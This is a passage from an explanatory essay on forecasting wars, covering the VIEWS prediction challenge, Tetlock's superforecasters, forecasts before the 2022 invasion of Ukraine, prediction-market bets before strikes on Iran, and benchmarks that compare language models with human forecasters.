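These are all civil wars, which are far more common than wars between states. A model of wars between states has fewer outbreaks to learn from and many more peaceful pairs of states for which it could raise false alarms. In *Predicting armed conflict*, Cederman and Weidmann (2017) think that larger datasets and better algorithms cannot overcome the rarity of wars or the way their causes change over time, and that short-term forecasts of violence in existing conflicts are more realistic.

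### VIEWS and its prediction challenge

VIEWS, an early-warning system run from Oslo and Uppsala, forecasts deaths in conflicts up to 36 months ahead. According to *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a project report from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the British, German and Canadian governments use the system's forecasts but rarely tell the researchers how.

In 2023 the system's researchers invited others to compete in forecasting deaths for July 2024 to June 2025, and thirteen teams took part. Each team had to give a range of possible death tolls and the probability of each, instead of one number, because a small chance of 1,000 deaths may matter more to a government than an average of ten.

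The main score was the *continuous ranked probability score*, which extends the Brier score to quantities. If 100 people die, a forecast of exactly 100 deaths scores 0 and a forecast of no deaths scores 100. A forecast that gives 0 and 100 deaths an even chance scores 25 whichever occurs.

The organisers also entered simple benchmarks, including one called Conflictology. It treats each of a country's last 12 monthly death counts as equally likely in the month being forecast. If a country had 600 deaths in one month and none in the other eleven, the benchmark gives a one-in-twelve chance of 600 deaths. In February 2025, with results for only part of the year, PRIO reported that Conflictology was ahead of every team, both for whole countries and for small map squares. The next strongest entries for the squares came from *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), whose models average many decision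 trees.

Like ShapeFinder, Conflictology cannot forecast a new war, because after 12 months without deaths it has only zeros to work from. It could still do well because most countries at peace stay at peace and most wars continue. It also cannot forecast sudden jumps in deaths. The fighting in eastern Ukraine killed at most a few hundred people in 2021, so on 1 January 2022 the benchmark would have given a month with thousands of deaths zero probability. 2022 became the deadliest year for armed conflict since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and Murphy, Sharpe and Huang (2024) write that recent conflicts have drawn more attention to failures to anticipate them.

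More elaborate models also get most of their accuracy from past violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) used only past violence and came close to the best version of VIEWS over 36 months. Its model gave a square with violence a higher risk than a square without it 93 percent of the time. But its *average precision*, roughly the share of warnings that prove correct, averaged over all possible cut-offs, was only 0.27. Violence occurs in so few squares that even a good ranking produces many false alarms.

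Accuracy also falls as forecasts extend further ahead. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), another model based only on past violence became gradually worse at telling dangerous places from safe ones in the later months of its forecast. Schincariol tested his forecasts of where deaths occur only six months ahead, because he thinks 12 months is probably too far for reliable forecasts of this kind.

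An earlier VIEWS competition asked teams to forecast changes in the number of deaths from October 2020 to March 2021. The best models beat a simple baseline, according to PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*. Models can therefore give some warning of change a few months ahead, although they still failed to predict changes more often than they failed to predict continuing war or peace.

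### Experts and superforecasters

Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's military spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did worse, on average, than someone who gave each answer a one-in-three chance. Simple rules that extended recent trends did better than both. Experts who explained most events with one big idea were less accurate than those who drew on several, which suggests that people who compare every crisis to Munich may also forecast poorly.

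Tetlock then helped run a forecasting tournament for an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers answered questions on world politics, including some about military clashes, and updated their probabilities as news came in. His team picked out the most accurate 2 percent, whom he called superforecasters. In their first year together, they had a Brier score of 0.125 on the scale used here, against 0.185 for the other volunteers. The tournament's own figures were 0.25 and 0.37 because its version of the score runs from 0 to 2.

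The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. They usually started from a base rate and adjusted it in small steps. Their accuracy shows that some people are skilled at forecasting political events. However, very few of the questions concerned the outbreak of a war between states, and a forecaster can have a good average on several hundred questions while doing badly on a handful of them.

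### Before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 was a good test for human forecasters because the danger had been public for months. From 16 December 2021 to 27 January 2022, the TRIP project at William & Mary asked international relations scholars at American universities whether Russia would use force against Ukraine's army or in more of Ukraine's territory within a year. Of the 362 respondents, 56 percent said yes, 24 percent said no and 20 percent did not know. Treating the 56 percent as a probability gives a Brier score of 0.19, somewhat better than the 0.25 for even odds. Leaving out those who did not know raises the share to 70 percent and improves the score to 0.09. These scores are only a rough guide, because the share of people who expect a war is not the same as the probability they would give it.

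American intelligence did better. By early December 2021, officials were telling reporters that Russia was planning an offensive for early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops. On 18 February 2022, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack. French intelligence saw the same buildup but did not expect an invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later explained that French analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost and that Russia had other options.

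The French analysts were right about how costly the war would be, but they did not expect Russia to start it. This partly supports Gartzke's argument, because Russia apparently expected a quick victory and badly underestimated how hard Ukrainians would fight. But outsiders who learned of Moscow's plans could forecast the war with some confidence, while those who reasoned from what a sensible government would do could not.

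### Betting on the wars with Iran

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a 30 percent forecast. Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, traders on Polymarket had bet more than $500 million on the timing of American strikes. The blockchain analysis firm Bubblemaps identified six new accounts that together made about $1 million from the contract for a strike by 28 February. They bought some of their shares for about ten cents each, hours before the first explosions.

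As a forecast, ten cents scores 0.81, which is terrible. However, the price of a contract with a deadline depends on when war is expected as well as how likely it is. Suppose traders are 60 percent sure of an attack in the next 60 days but have no idea which day it will be. The chance for any particular day is then only 1 percent, so a contract that expires tomorrow should be very cheap even if war is likely. A market can therefore score badly on such a contract even when its traders correctly expect a war.

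The purchases also raise the suspicion that some buyers had inside information. In February 2026, Israeli prosecutors had charged an army reservist and a civilian with using secret information to bet on Israeli military operations. Insider trades make prices more accurate only if they are early and large enough to move the market, and a government preparing a surprise attack has a strong reason to prevent them.

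### Language models as forecasters

Language models can also forecast a war by estimating its probability directly, without simulating the governments' decisions. Researchers can test these forecasts on events that have not happened yet, so the outcomes cannot be in the training data.

ForecastBench, a test by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly compares language models with human forecasters on new questions. In October 2025 the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, and superforecasters did better, with 0.081. Based on the trend, the researchers expected the models to catch up around the end of 2026. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the gap has probably narrowed or closed.

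Some of the test's questions come from a database of violent events and ask, for example, whether a country will have more such events next month than usual. Most of these questions concern continuing violence, which even a simple average of recent months predicts well, so answering them correctly does not show that a model could have forecast the invasion of Ukraine.

Another test, FutureX, gives AI systems new questions every week about many kinds of events. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a system called FutureGPTv1 that ranked first overall on FutureX on 17 June 2026. The ranking compares systems with one another over eight weeks, so it does not show how often their forecasts are right. Scores from different weeks are not comparable because the questions change.

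Models could have an advantage because they can read thousands of reports on many disputes every day, while even a diligent superforecaster follows only a few. That should help most where warnings are public, as they were in the winter of 2021–22, and much less where an attacker keeps its plans secret.

### What many cases add to one

Statistical models also draw on past wars, and King and Zeng's distance serves the same purpose as the similarity scores in structured analogies. But a model uses every case in the data, including those that stayed peaceful, whereas people often choose a single analogy after deciding what to recommend.

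Data on many wars also support some forecasts that no single analogy could. The Correlates of War project counts about one new war between states every two years from 1816 to 2007. If such wars start independently of one another, the chance that at least one begins in a given year is about 39 percent. That forecast would have been useful to an insurer or an aid agency throughout the period, even though it does not identify which states will fight.

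Models and superforecasters also produce recorded forecasts that can be checked later. After ten years, anyone could see that the Oslo forecasts had missed Libya and Syria. Officials who warned of another Munich in 1956 or 1962 gave no probability, so their supporters could always say the danger had been real.

But models depend on the past as much as analogies do. Conflictology is in effect an analogy to a single case, the same country last year, and partway through the challenge it was ahead of every team. Every model also assumes that the factors behind past wars will matter about as much in the next one. If nuclear weapons, drones or a new kind of alliance have changed how much those factors matter, the model will be wrong about many countries at once, and its users may not find out until a war breaks out despite a forecast probability near zero.
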